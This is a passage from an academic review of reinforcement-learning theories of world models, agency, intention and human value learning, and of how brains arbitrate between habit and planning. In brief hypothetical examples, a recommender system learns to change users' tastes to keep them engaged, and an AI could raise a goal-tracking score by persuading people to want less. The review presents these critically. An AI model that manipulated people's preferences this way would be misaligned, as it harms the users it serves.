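So a model's format helps explain how quickly an agent can revise the model and how much work it takes to use, but it does not determine what the model is about. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo point to evidence that the place-cell system also handles "distances" between abstract concepts, so one format can serve for different contents. The same content could also be stored in different formats. For example, a neural network could store the same six transitions as Dyna's table.

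### Models as explanations and justifications

Butlin proposes instead that a model represents features of the environment that can explain a system's inputs or justify its outputs. For the agent in the four-state world, the inputs are the states and rewards it encounters, and the outputs are its actions. Its model contains the facts that going left from state 1 leads to state 2 and that going left again leads to food, which together justify going left. The stored value of 9 for going left shows only that it is better than going right, which has a value of 7.29.

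Butlin contrasts the two systems by the information each has that could justify its choice. A model-free system has the information that an action is best, while a model-based system also has information about what is good about it. In state 3, for example, the stored values favour going left, by 8.1 to 4, although going right leads straight to the water. An agent with only the last column of the table has no information that would explain this. The explanation is in the model, which represents that left leads back to state 1 and that the food is only two steps from there.

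Storing the facts separately also makes the agent flexible. If the food becomes worthless, the agent can correct one entry in its model and recalculate. Five of the six values then change, and going right becomes the best action in state 1, by 3.6 to 2.92. Flexibility and justification go together in Butlin's account because the same information justifies an action and lets the agent reconsider it when circumstances change.

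An agent with a model might also be easier to predict, because an observer who could read the model would know what the agent expects from each action. The observer would still need to know what the agent values and how far ahead it searches. This point about prediction is an inference from Butlin's argument, not part of it.

Butlin uses motor control to argue that whether something is a model depends on the task. Many theories of movement hold that the brain predicts where the arm will end up after each command to the muscles. When the task is choosing a command, these predictions belong to a model, because they can justify a particular command as the one that brings the hand to the cup. They cannot justify choosing tea over coffee, because the mechanics of the arm favour neither drink, so they are not part of a model for that choice.

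The same goes for stored values. The agent in the four-state world uses the last column of the table only to rank actions. But suppose a second agent had a copy of that column and had to predict where the first agent will go. The second agent could use the values to explain what it observes, and for that task they would be part of a model.

The content view has its own difficulty with simple detectors. If the cricket's cell represents ultrasound, it merely registers the input. If it represents a nearby bat, it represents a cause that would explain the input, and the cell would seem to be a very small model. Deciding between these requires a theory of what such states represent, and Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, notes that leading theories still struggle with simple cases after decades of research. This problem matters a great deal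 for brains, and for neural networks whose designers did not decide what each part should represent, but less for Dyna, because its program fixes what each column of the table records.

Pesonen would avoid the problem by giving up the idea that a representation needs one determinate content. On this view, which comes from the philosophy of science, something represents a system if it lets its user draw inferences that are good enough for some purpose. For example, biologists learn about predators and prey from the Lotka–Volterra equations, although these simplify so much that they are literally false. Dyna's table clearly counts as a representation on this view, because the agent uses it to infer what will follow from an action. But a table of stored values also supports an inference about which action to take. Telling a world model from a value table would still require looking at what the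 inferences are about, so Pesonen's view does not replace Butlin's distinction.

### From agency to acting for reasons

Someone acts for a reason when they act because of something that favours the action, such as taking an umbrella because it is raining. If an agent's model contains what justifies an action, an agent that uses the model to choose might also act for a reason.

Butlin has also defended a weaker claim, about which systems are agents at all. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. According to Dretske, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets acts because it has learned to peck when its visual system is in a certain state, and it learned this because that state correlates with red pellets. Butlin objects that this theory would also count AlexNet, a neural network that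 learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, as an agent. AlexNet has internal patterns that correlate with pandas, and it has learned to give the label "panda" because they do, but it pursues no goal.

Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because they help it do well later. Model-free learning is enough for this. In the four-state world, the step from state 1 to state 2 brings no reward, but Q-learning gradually passes value back from the food until that step has a value of 9. The agent then takes the step because it makes reaching the food possible. AlexNet could not learn to behave this way, since its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

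*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher threshold than Butlin's, making the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's own actions the essential property of agency. On that definition, a purely model-free learner is not an agent, however well it plays a video game. Butlin's lower threshold has the advantage of marking a real difference between AlexNet and a Q-learner, whereas the higher one would class both as non-agents.

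Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, reserves a more demanding status for systems that use a model for forward search, which are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The central step in the argument, quoted in Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency*, is that such systems represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". For example, a planner in state 1 represents the facts that going left leads to state 2 and that going left again leads to food. Given the value of food, these facts favour going left, and they make the planner do so. If either fact changed in its model, the planner would recalculate and might go right.

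Dung objects that this describes only goal-directed control. In the philosophical tradition, an agent's reasons are beliefs and desires that belong to the agent as a whole. If calculating outcomes were enough, a person's motor system would have reasons too, since it may calculate the results of muscle commands in ways that the person cannot feel or reflect on. Dung therefore requires beliefs that the agent can combine flexibly with one another and with different desires, and that it revises in response to new evidence. Dung also suggests that the agent may need to be able to consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them.

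The point about the motor system is strong. It means that forward search somewhere inside an agent does not automatically give the agent itself a reason, so supporters of Butlin's view need to explain which searches count. The question hardly arises for a simple program whose single planner controls everything it does, but it would for a robot with one planner for moving its arm and another for organizing its errands.

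Reflection is harder to defend as a requirement. A toddler who drags a stool to the biscuit shelf seems to act for a reason long before being able to ask whether the reason is a good one. Dung presents beliefs and reflection as together sufficient for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether they are necessary. Dung also thinks it conceivable that present or near-future model-based systems have the required kind of belief. So the disagreement with Butlin is partly about which of two abilities counts as acting for reasons. The weaker ability, acting on facts about outcomes, can at least be tested, since an agent that has it should change its behaviour when those facts change.

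### Does Dyna act for reasons?

Dyna complicates this account because it uses its model in advance, not at the moment of choice. Butlin's condition for acting for reasons is forward search, so basic Dyna appears not to meet it, even though its table was Butlin's example of a model. If this is right, an agent can have a world model and still not act for reasons.

Arguably, though, an agent can act for a reason it isn't considering at the time. A person may decide in the evening to take the early train because of roadworks, then walk to the station in the morning without thinking about them. We would still say that the roadworks were the reason. Similarly, a Dyna agent that has rehearsed the trip to the food goes left because of facts in its model, which had their effect earlier, during the rehearsal.

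The comparison fails if the facts change overnight. Someone who hears on the way out that the roadworks are over can reconsider, because they remember why they chose the train. Dyna keeps only the resulting number, which combines the effects of real and simulated steps. If the food's entry in the model drops to 0 and the agent has no time to rehearse, it still goes left, although its model now contains a decisive reason to go right. It is therefore natural to say that reasons guide Dyna's planning but not each of its choices.

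Whether a Dyna agent counts as using its model seems to be a matter of degree, depending on how soon a change in the model affects what the agent does. If the agent simulated steps from its present state just before each action, it would differ only slightly from one that used forward search. An agent that ran simulations only once a week would be almost entirely habitual.

An agent with a successor representation doesn't search ahead, but it chooses to go left based on how often it expects to reach the food that way and how much the food is worth. Both facts count in favour of going left. If acting for reasons is a matter of acting on such facts, forward search may be sufficient for it but not necessary. However, the agent's predictions assume it will keep following its present policy, so it can overlook a reason that depends on its doing something new.

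### Intention without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent can act intentionally without a model. They compare model-free agents with System 1, psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking, in contrast to the slow, effortful thinking of System 2. Most of what people do comes from fast thinking, and we still consider much of it intentional. Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists dispute Kahneman's division, so they do not base their argument on it.

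Their concern is partly legal. Many laws define a wrong by its purpose, as with fraud or with pricing meant to drive a competitor out of business. If an algorithm could never have intentions, nobody could apply such laws to what it does. For a definition they turn to the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that someone does an act with the intention of bringing about a result under three conditions:

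1. They want the result.
2. They believe that the act might bring it about.
3. They act because of that belief.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward for a result can stand in for wanting that result. In training, the agent takes an action more often because it tends to produce the rewarded result, and this history might stand in for believing that the action will produce the result and for acting on that belief. They admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, since the agent cannot predict what its action will do.

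They also consider Duff's test, which says that people intend an effect if they would regard the action as a failure without it. The comparable measure of failure for an agent with stored values is its prediction error. If it goes left expecting 10 and gets nothing, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. But we can't tell from this error that the agent was after the food, because replacing the food with a different one also worth 10 would give an error of 0. Judged by its errors alone, the agent was aiming at 10 units of reward from any source. The dopamine neurons of Takahashi's rats, by contrast, did respond to such a swap of flavours.

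Human habits support the case for intention in model-free agents less than they seem to. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional. But he requires the person to have formed a relevant conscious intention at some point, even if not on this occasion. Someone who drives to work without thinking, for example, once decided to work there and looked up the way. Leaving consciousness aside, Dyna has a similar history, because its stored values come partly from planning. An agent that has learned only by trial and error has never represented a result and chosen an action to bring it about.

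Ashton and Franklin conclude, more modestly than their title suggests, that we can call a model-free agent intentional only if we consider it together with the environment in which it trained. In that environment, an analyst can see that only food earned the agent its reward. Their example is a system that recommends videos or articles and learns to keep people engaged. If it can do this only by changing what its users like, they think it might intend that change, because whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means. But they accept that the agent cannot trace this connection itself, so someone outside it who has a causal model must do so.

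Much of Butlin's distinction still holds despite this. An investigator could look in a planner's model for a prediction that users' tastes will change and check whether the planner's choice depends on it, but a model-free recommender contains no such prediction. Ashton and Franklin also observe that an instruction such as "do not lie" is hard to give to a model-free agent, because it doesn't represent what its words will lead someone to believe. The intention they attribute to such an agent is real enough to matter to a court, but it belongs to the agent and its training together.

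Behaviour may settle some cases. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define an agent's intention by the reasons for which it chooses its decision, and use this definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learners and language models from their behaviour. To apply any behavioural test to a model-free agent, though, an investigator must decide whether to let it learn during the test. If its values are frozen after training, the agent at the junction keeps going left for ever after the food becomes worthless, so the food can hardly be its reason. If it is still learning, it turns right on the sixth trip.

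## If people value things through several systems, which values should an AI learn?

People's behavior is an unreliable guide to what they value, since some of it may be habit. This would matter a great deal if people built powerful autonomous AI agents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019 that such agents should learn what individual people value and base their objectives on that. An AI that served the public, for example, might learn the values of many people and promote an aggregate of them. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, points out that people value things in several ways, so a designer has to decide which of these values the AI should learn.

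"Alignment" here means giving AI agents values that lead them to benefit people. Butlin lists four kinds of candidate:

- Choices and dispositions to choose, which is how Russell understands preferences.
- Evaluative attitudes, such as desires, intentions and beliefs about what is good.
- The learned values of actions and outcomes that reinforcement learning describes. These belong to processes in the brain, and a person may not be aware of them.
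- Dispositions to take pleasure in certain things or to treat them as rewards. The reward function belongs here.

### A smoker who wants to quit

Suppose someone smokes a cigarette after lunch every day but wants to quit. Let the relief be worth 5 and the added risk of illness −8, after discounting for the delay. Not smoking is worth 0. A model-free system has stored a value of 5 for smoking, because the illness has not yet happened and so has not lowered that value. A model-based system that includes the risk of illness calculates 5 − 8 = −3.

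In the hybrid learner that Daw and colleagues fitted, choices depend on a weighted average of the two systems' values. If the smoker chooses this way, with a weight of 40% on planning, lighting up has a value of 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 5 = 1.8, and the smoker lights up. The value falls below 0 only when the planning weight exceeds 62.5%. That may happen on a quiet evening, when the smoker throws away the packet and signs up for a course on quitting.

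An AI would draw a different conclusion under each target:

| What the AI learns | What it infers | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Choices after lunch | The smoker prefers smoking | Keep cigarettes in stock |
| Desires | The smoker wants a cigarette and wants to quit | Nothing definite until it has a rule for ranking the two desires |
| Learned values | Lighting up is worth 5 in one system and −3 in the other | Act on whichever system it gives more weight |
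| Reward function | Relief is worth 5 and the illness −8 | Help the smoker quit |

Even the person's choices give no single answer if the AI looks beyond lunch, because signing up for the course is also a choice. The reward function does give a single answer. Both systems in this example use the same rewards, and they disagree only because one has no experience of the illness. An AI that knew the rewards could do the sum itself and get −3. So a conflict between habit and plan does not prove that a person has two sets of basic values.

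### Would a high-scoring life be a good one?

Butlin proposes testing any set of values an AI might learn by asking whether a life that scored highly by them would be good for the person living it. The values implied by the smoker's choices after lunch fail this test, because a life that scored highly by them would include a lot of smoking.

Applying the test requires some idea of what makes a life good, and philosophers disagree about that. Hedonists think it is pleasure, and desire-satisfaction theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Butlin uses their lists as a rough check, without assuming that the theory is true. The lists include pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship and virtue, as well as "perfectionist" goods such as knowledge, achievement, developed abilities and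 excellence in work or play.

Butlin's other check is the Experience Machine, Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. The machine gives its users whatever experiences they like, but their friends and achievements in it aren't real. Many philosophers judge that life in the machine would not be good, so Butlin distrusts any target that would give a high score to simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. A strict hedonist would reject this check.

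An AI could also promote the goods on the list instead of learning people's values. But it would still have to learn from each person how much each good matters to them, because the list doesn't specify this.

Butlin's test covers only what is good for the person whose values the AI learns. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it is far from obvious that AIs should follow human preferences, and point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists. A sadist's values could pass Butlin's test and still be a terrible guide for a powerful AI.

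### The case for the reward function

In reinforcement learning, the reward function defines the best behaviour as whatever brings the most reward, and it also describes the feedback an agent learns from. Based on the second role, Butlin defines a human reward function as a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having certain values for the purpose of learning. The word "innate" excludes learned values, which also drive learning, as when the value stored for a corridor changes the value of turning towards it.

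A normal human reward function would assign positive values to food, sex and some social interactions, and negative values to injury and illness. People have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships, so these are not rewards in this sense. Butlin regards the reward function as a person's most fundamental values, since their other values depend on it and on their circumstances. For example, a smoker could have the same reward function as a twin who has never tried cigarettes.

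If high social reward requires real friendships and family relationships, a high-reward life would be good in important ways. It would include good relationships, plenty of food, little physical suffering and, presumably, happiness. Perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing.

Butlin answers that learning may itself be rewarding. Psychologists argue that people are motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals for their own sake. Jürgen Schmidhuber, and separately Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, explain part of this by proposing that progress in learning acts as a reward. Someone who mistranslates 50 words in 100 one week and 30 the next would be rewarded for that progress. Someone who studies words they already know, or strings of random letters, would make no progress and get no reward. So a high-reward life would include acquiring knowledge and skills, and Butlin suggests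 that other rewards of this kind might add achievement and excellence.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a simulation that suggests why evolution might have produced such rewards. For the first half of their lives, the simulated agents could not do anything that increased their fitness. The best reward function still rewarded them for learning simple actions in that period, because they later needed those actions for more complex behaviour.

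This makes the reward function a better candidate than it first appears. But a person could get a lot of learning progress from endless puzzles made for that purpose, and convincing artificial company might provide social reward without friendship. Whether a high-reward life passes the test depends on exactly what triggers these rewards, and nobody has a complete list of the triggers.

### Doubts about the reward function

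In standard reinforcement learning theory, the agent receives reward from outside itself. An animal's environment sends it no reward signal, so its brain has to use what it senses to judge how rewarding a situation is, then produce the signal itself. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* explains that the theory's "agent" is only part of the animal, because the critic that issues the rewards is also inside the animal's head. Butlin attributes to Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, the view that the agent is like a homunculus, a little person inside the mind. If reward is whatever signal reaches this inner agent, an electrode in the right place could give someone a high-reward life.

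The smoker's case also depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. If the agent is a system inside the brain, a cigarette gives it plenty of reward, because nicotine acts directly on the brain's reward circuits. If the agent is the whole person and rewards are things in the world, tobacco is only something the person has learned to like.

Butlin also questions whether pleasure is the same thing as reward. If it is, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one in the Experience Machine. This does not follow if pleasure only signals reward, since a signal can be false, or if pleasure is one of several kinds of reward. Sotala cites evidence from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge that "liking" something and "wanting" it depend on different brain processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. Pleasure is therefore unlikely to be the only thing that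 drives people's choices.

Butlin's most serious doubt is whether each person has one reward function. He says researchers widely accept that people learn values through several systems, and each system might have its own reward function. Suppose the smoker's model-free system assigns nicotine a reward of 5, while the model-based system assigns it 0 and rewards only health. The AI can no longer settle the conflict by adding up the rewards, because it would first have to decide which system's rewards count. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people come to value things, in which case they may have no reward function at all.

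### Rewards as progress towards goals

That last possibility comes from a 2019 article. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox. A designer can give a video-game agent the game's score as its reward, but nothing in nature awards points. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations, and an animal has to infer what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield propose that it compares its present state with a desired state, or setpoint, and that an action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the distance:

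reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose an animal is 2 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the setpoint is √(2² + 4²) = 4.47. One unit of water would reduce this to √(2² + 3²) = 3.61, and one unit of food to √(1² + 4²) = 4.12. The reward is the reduction in distance, so the water brings 0.87 and the food 0.35. As the animal drinks, the difference shrinks and then reverses.

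Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form further setpoints for things like financial stability, health and moral worth. A student who decides to become a lawyer can then judge each step by whether it brings that goal closer, without comparing every possible future. In one of their experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo and earned money according to the number of lions or elephants, whichever was smaller. Their choices depended on both how many animals were on offer and which kind they were short of. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the game's rules rewarded balance.

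An AI that adopted this view would try to learn a person's setpoints. The smoker has one for health and, in effect, one for nicotine. A nicotine patch would bring the smoker closer to both, but an AI that had learned only how often the person smokes would have no particular reason to suggest one.

However, reward in this sense is a poor measure of a whole life. Undiscounted rewards over a lifetime add up to the person's distance from their goals at the start minus their distance at the end, because all the distances in between cancel. Someone who spent fifty years close to their goals would score no better than someone who reached them on the final day. An AI would do better to track how close the person is to their goals throughout life, but it could still raise that score by persuading the person to want less.

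Juechems and Summerfield say they do not know how people set their goals. Their theory treats reward as progress towards goals, so it would be circular if people chose goals for the reward they bring. They think that friends and advertising play a part. If so, an AI that served a person's goals would also serve the goals that advertisers had instilled.

### Reward signals as evidence

One of de Font-Reaulx's (2026) objections to this view in *Evidentialism about Reward* also concerns the origin of goals. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like a kind of learning, but learning needs an aim, which the goal was supposed to provide. De Font-Reaulx is equally critical of the view that reward is an innate signal, because it would make science and love mere means to the signals that food or sex produce, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced those signals.

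De Font-Reaulx's solution separates the two roles of the reward function. Reward signals train the brain's stored values, but they are only evidence of "basic value", which is what the mind is trying to obtain. Similarly, the brain uses signals from the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, just as people can correct for an optical illusion once they know about it.

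On this account, the smoker's response to nicotine is misleading evidence that an AI should discount. It should also discount an electrode's signals, which would remove Butlin's worry about brain stimulation. But the AI then has to find out what the smoker's basic value is. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary model-free learning arrives at the right values if the signals are correct on average. It fails if they are systematically wrong, for instance if the signal responds to sugar while basic value depends on healthy eating. An AI could not tell from the signals alone whether a person's signals are correct on average or systematically wrong.

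Basic value may not pass Butlin's test either. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in regulating motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. In one example, Kurt pursues holiness, and we could explain his psychology even if holiness did not exist. A life that scored highly for holiness would not necessarily be good for Kurt.

### Learned values, and means mistaken for ends

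Sotala would have an AI learn the values people have acquired. Sotala defines human values as concepts that have taken on a positive or negative feeling because they cover situations in which a person has received rewards. That feeling could be how the brain stores value. It changes with the body's needs, as when rats deprived of salt start to like a taste they normally reject. It also spreads to whatever comes before those situations, much as value does in Q-learning, so someone attacked in a street may later feel afraid just thinking about walking there.

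This target includes the books, sports and particular friends that Butlin's reward function leaves out, as well as whatever a person has learned in bad circumstances. Sotala provisionally prioritizes what people like over what they merely want, which would discount a craving for cigarettes that the smoker no longer enjoys. The wish to quit would show up as a bad feeling about being a smoker. But Sotala concedes that the theory does not fully explain why people act against such wishes, or how several learning mechanisms in the brain would fit into it.

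Learned values become dangerous if an AI treats them as rewards to maximise. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) demonstrate this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a three-state example. We can think of the states as an ordinary day worth 0, a packing day worth −1 and a holiday worth 20. Each one-day holiday requires a packing day, and about 15 ordinary days pass between trips. Taking every possible holiday brings a total of 19 every 17 days, or about 1.1 a day.

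Packing has a high value because a holiday follows. Relative to an ordinary day, the value of packing is about 16.8 and that of the holiday is about 18.9. If an AI treated these values as rewards, each day of packing would seem to bring 16.8, while the full 17-day cycle would average only (16.8 + 18.9) / 17 = 2.1 a day. The AI would therefore keep the person packing forever, at a true reward of −1 a day.

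A common method of learning rewards can lead to this mistake. People choose between two short sequences of events, and the method assumes they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen afterwards. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each sequence is a single step and people judge future rewards correctly, the method recovers their values instead of their rewards, given enough data. Longer sequences give a mixture of the two, and even a slight mixture can lead to the same result when the final reward is large and rare enough. So an AI built to learn Butlin's reward function from people's choices might end up with their learned values instead, without its designers noticing.

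Rewards and learned values may still leave out some of what a person values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values aspects of her old life, because those aspects survive in how she divides up her options. An AI that knew all her rewards and learned values would still miss this. It is less clear that the AI should act on it, since Masha rejects the religious rule that separates meat from dairy.

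### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption that an aligned AI should satisfy people's preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct it from reasons and values that the ranking does not reveal. Two people may both choose vegetables over ice cream, one for the taste and the other for health. If a healthy ice cream becomes available, only the second person has a reason to switch, but an AI that has learned only their rankings cannot predict which of them that is.

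Some values may also lack a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Someone may think that neither option is better and that they are not equally good either, but an AI that gives each a single number has to rank them or treat them as equal. The usual kind of reward function also scores each moment separately, so it cannot easily express the importance of keeping a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier.

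They also criticise how AI systems infer preferences from behaviour. The usual model assumes that people mostly choose what they value more and otherwise make random mistakes, with

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is its expected utility, and β sets how reliably people choose the better option. If the smoker lights up after 29 lunches in 30 and β is 1, the model infers that smoking is worth ln 29, or about 3.4, more than not smoking. The stronger the habit, the stronger the preference it infers.

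Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models that account for people's limited time and computing power. Such a model can treat a habit as a way to avoid the time and effort of planning, and give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. It would give more weight to the smoker's decision to sign up for the course than to any one cigarette after lunch. This is a good reason for an AI to distinguish habits from plans even if both serve the same rewards, although people can also make bad decisions after long thought.

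More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with standards suited to an AI's social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. They accept that learned rewards are adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Agreed standards could forbid an assistant from exploiting the smoker's craving or hiding the cigarettes without permission. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe helpfulness as working out someone's goals and judging whether an action advances them. If the smoker asked for a cigarette after lunch, the assistant would still have to decide which of the smoker's goals to help with.

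## How should an agent divide its decisions between stored values and planning?

An agent that can both look up stored values and plan needs a way to decide how much to rely on each, a process psychologists call *arbitration*. Whether the smoker lit up depended on the weight given to planning. Neuroscientists have proposed four main explanations of how brains set that weight. Designers of artificial agents have mostly used planning to improve the stored policy instead, so the two methods work together more than they compete.

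### Using the less uncertain value

The 2005 paper that matched habits with model-free learning also contained a theory of arbitration. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, assumed that each system estimates a range of possible values for an action, not just one number. The wider the range, the larger its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The brain then uses the estimate with the smaller variance:

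Q(s,a) = Q(planner) if Var(planner) < Var(stored), and Q(stored) otherwise

Variance here measures the agent's uncertainty about an action's value, not the randomness of the rewards. If an agent is sure that a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time, it has no uncertainty about the lever's value, although it can't predict the result of the next press.

The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. A planner can apply each new observation to every action it affects, so its uncertainty falls early. But a long search needs shortcuts, and Daw and colleagues assume every step of the search adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds no such error, but stored values improve slowly because information about the food moves back only one step per visit. Both systems also assume the world may change, so they give old experience less and less weight and never become completely certain.

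Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. Early in training, the planner's estimates were more certain for both actions. Later, the stored value for pressing became more certain than the planner's estimate, and devaluing the food no longer affected pressing. The planner kept control of going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food and so takes less searching. It also kept control of both steps when the rat could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, because the same amount of experience had to cover more actions. This result matches Colwill and Rescorla's experiments, in which rats did not form habits despite long training. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about the tray is more limited.

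The theory also gives a new explanation of why some rats had to taste sucrose again before they stopped working for it. Daw and colleagues suggest that the second taste reduces the uncertainty in what the planner had already learned, so planning can take over from habit. If so, rats with a damaged habit system should not need the second taste.

### Planning when the answer could change the choice

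Being more certain is of little use if it leads to the same choice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that an animal plans only when better information is worth the time it takes. Their rule starts from what the animal would gain by discovering that the true value of an action is q:

- If the action currently looks best, the gain is the value of the second-best action minus q, provided q is the lower of the two.
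- If another action looks best, the gain is q minus the value of that action, provided q is the higher of the two.
- Otherwise the discovery would not change the choice, and the gain is 0.

Averaging the gain over all the values that the stored estimate allows gives the value of perfect information, VPI. The animal plans if

VPI(s,a) > R̄ × τ

where R̄ is the average reward it has recently been getting per second and τ is the number of seconds that planning takes. The right-hand side is the reward it would otherwise have earned in that time.

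Suppose an agent at the junction has had some practice, and its stored estimates allow these values:

| Path | Possible true values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 (25%), 6 (50%), 8 (25%) | 6 |
| Right | 1 (25%), 5 (50%), 9 (25%) | 5 |

If the agent acts at once, it goes left, where it expects 6, rather than right, where it expects 5. Planning about the right path would change its choice only if that path turned out to be worth 9, which would gain it 9 − 6 = 3. The probability of this is 0.25, so the value of perfect information (VPI) is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Planning about the left path would change its choice only if that path turned out to be worth 4, which also has a probability of 0.25. The agent would then go right and gain 5 − 4 = 1, so the VPI is 0.25. If planning about one path takes two seconds and the agent has been earning 0.2 per second, it forgoes 0.4 by planning. It should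 therefore plan about the right path, where the VPI is greater than 0.4, and rely on the stored value for the left.

With more practice, the possible values for the right path might narrow to 4, 5 and 6. None is higher than the left path's 6, so the VPI drops to 0 and the agent goes left without planning. Even with the original estimates, the agent would act at once if it had been earning 0.5 per second, because planning for two seconds would then mean forgoing a reward of 1.

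The two theories differ when one action is clearly better. If the left path were worth about 20, nothing the agent could learn about the right path would change its choice, so under Keramati's rule it would not plan. Under the 2005 rule, the agent would still use the planner's estimate for the right path whenever that estimate had a lower variance than the stored one, whose variance is 8 in the table.

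Keramati and colleagues simulated the devaluation experiment after 40 and 240 training trials. After 40 trials the agent was still planning, and devaluation immediately cut its lever pressing to chance. By about 100 trials it had stopped planning, and after 240 it kept pressing for the devalued food. As the unrewarded test continued, its average reward fell, so it had less reward to lose by taking time to plan, and it started planning again. The model also explains why people respond more slowly when they are still learning a rule or when the rule has just changed. It fits the behaviour of Hasz and Redish's rats, which looked back and forth at the first junction mostly early in a session. It is less accurate for unpractised people choosing among different numbers of options, because it predicts that response times grow linearly with the number of options when they actually grow logarithmically.

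The rule's main weakness is that it assumes planning reveals the true values. It doesn't account for the accuracy of the agent's world model, so an agent with a very poor model would plan as often as one with a perfect model. Under the rule, someone who had just received clear instructions would also plan no more than before.

### Tracking each system's errors

Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty proposed in 2014 that the brain judges each system by its recent prediction errors. For stored values these are reward prediction errors, and for the planner they are state prediction errors. In simplified form, the brain keeps a running average E of the size of the reward errors δ and turns it into a reliability score:

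E ← E + η(|δ| − E)

reliability = 1 − E / (largest possible error)

Here η (eta) sets how quickly old errors fade. If the largest possible error is 10 and recent errors have averaged 2, the stored values have a reliability of 0.8. The model estimates the planner's reliability from its state errors by a different statistical method. It then converts the two scores into a planning weight, with a slight bias towards stored values because they take less effort. This weight sets the mix of the two systems' values, as in the hybrid learner for the two-step task. Kool and colleagues point out that this gives one weight for each system as a whole, whereas the 2005 theory compares the systems separately for every action.

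Lee and colleagues tested the theory with brain scans and found that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex followed the reliability of both systems. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* replicated this. Activity there was most closely related to the reliability of whichever system was more reliable on a given trial, as one might expect of a region that compares them. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, a later study that scanned 28 people, again found the two error signals the theory depends on. State errors appeared in the insula and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and reward errors in the ventral striatum.

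These are correlations, and a region that follows the more reliable system might just reflect how confident someone is in the coming choice. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which magnetic pulses disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during the two-step task, and people relied more on model-free control. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it suggests only that planning needs the region, not that arbitration happens there.

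### Weighing reward against effort

Kool and colleagues start from the finding that people avoid mental effort. Given a choice between tasks that differ in how much mental control they demand, people tend to pick the easier one, though they will do the harder one for enough pay. Kool and colleagues therefore propose that the brain learns how much reward each system earns in a given task, and subtracts a cost, c, from the planner's total. In simplified form, it plans if

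reward from planning − reward from stored values > c

This theory predicts that people plan more when more money is at stake, but only in tasks where planning earns more. The original two-step task cannot test the first half of that prediction, because planners earn no more in it than model-free learners. Kool and colleagues therefore built a task in which planners earn more. Each trial begins at random in one of two starting positions. From either one, the player chooses between the same two destinations and always reaches the one chosen. Each destination gives a number of points that drifts over time. A planner who finds a good destination from one start will also go there from the other, but a model-free learner has to discover it separately from each. Among 184 players of the new task, those who planned more earned more (a correlation of 0.55), whereas among 197 players of the original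 task the correlation was only 0.10 and not significant.

Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman then varied the stakes in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). At the start of each trial, players learned whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large. They planned more on high-stakes trials in the new task, but the stakes made no difference in the original task.

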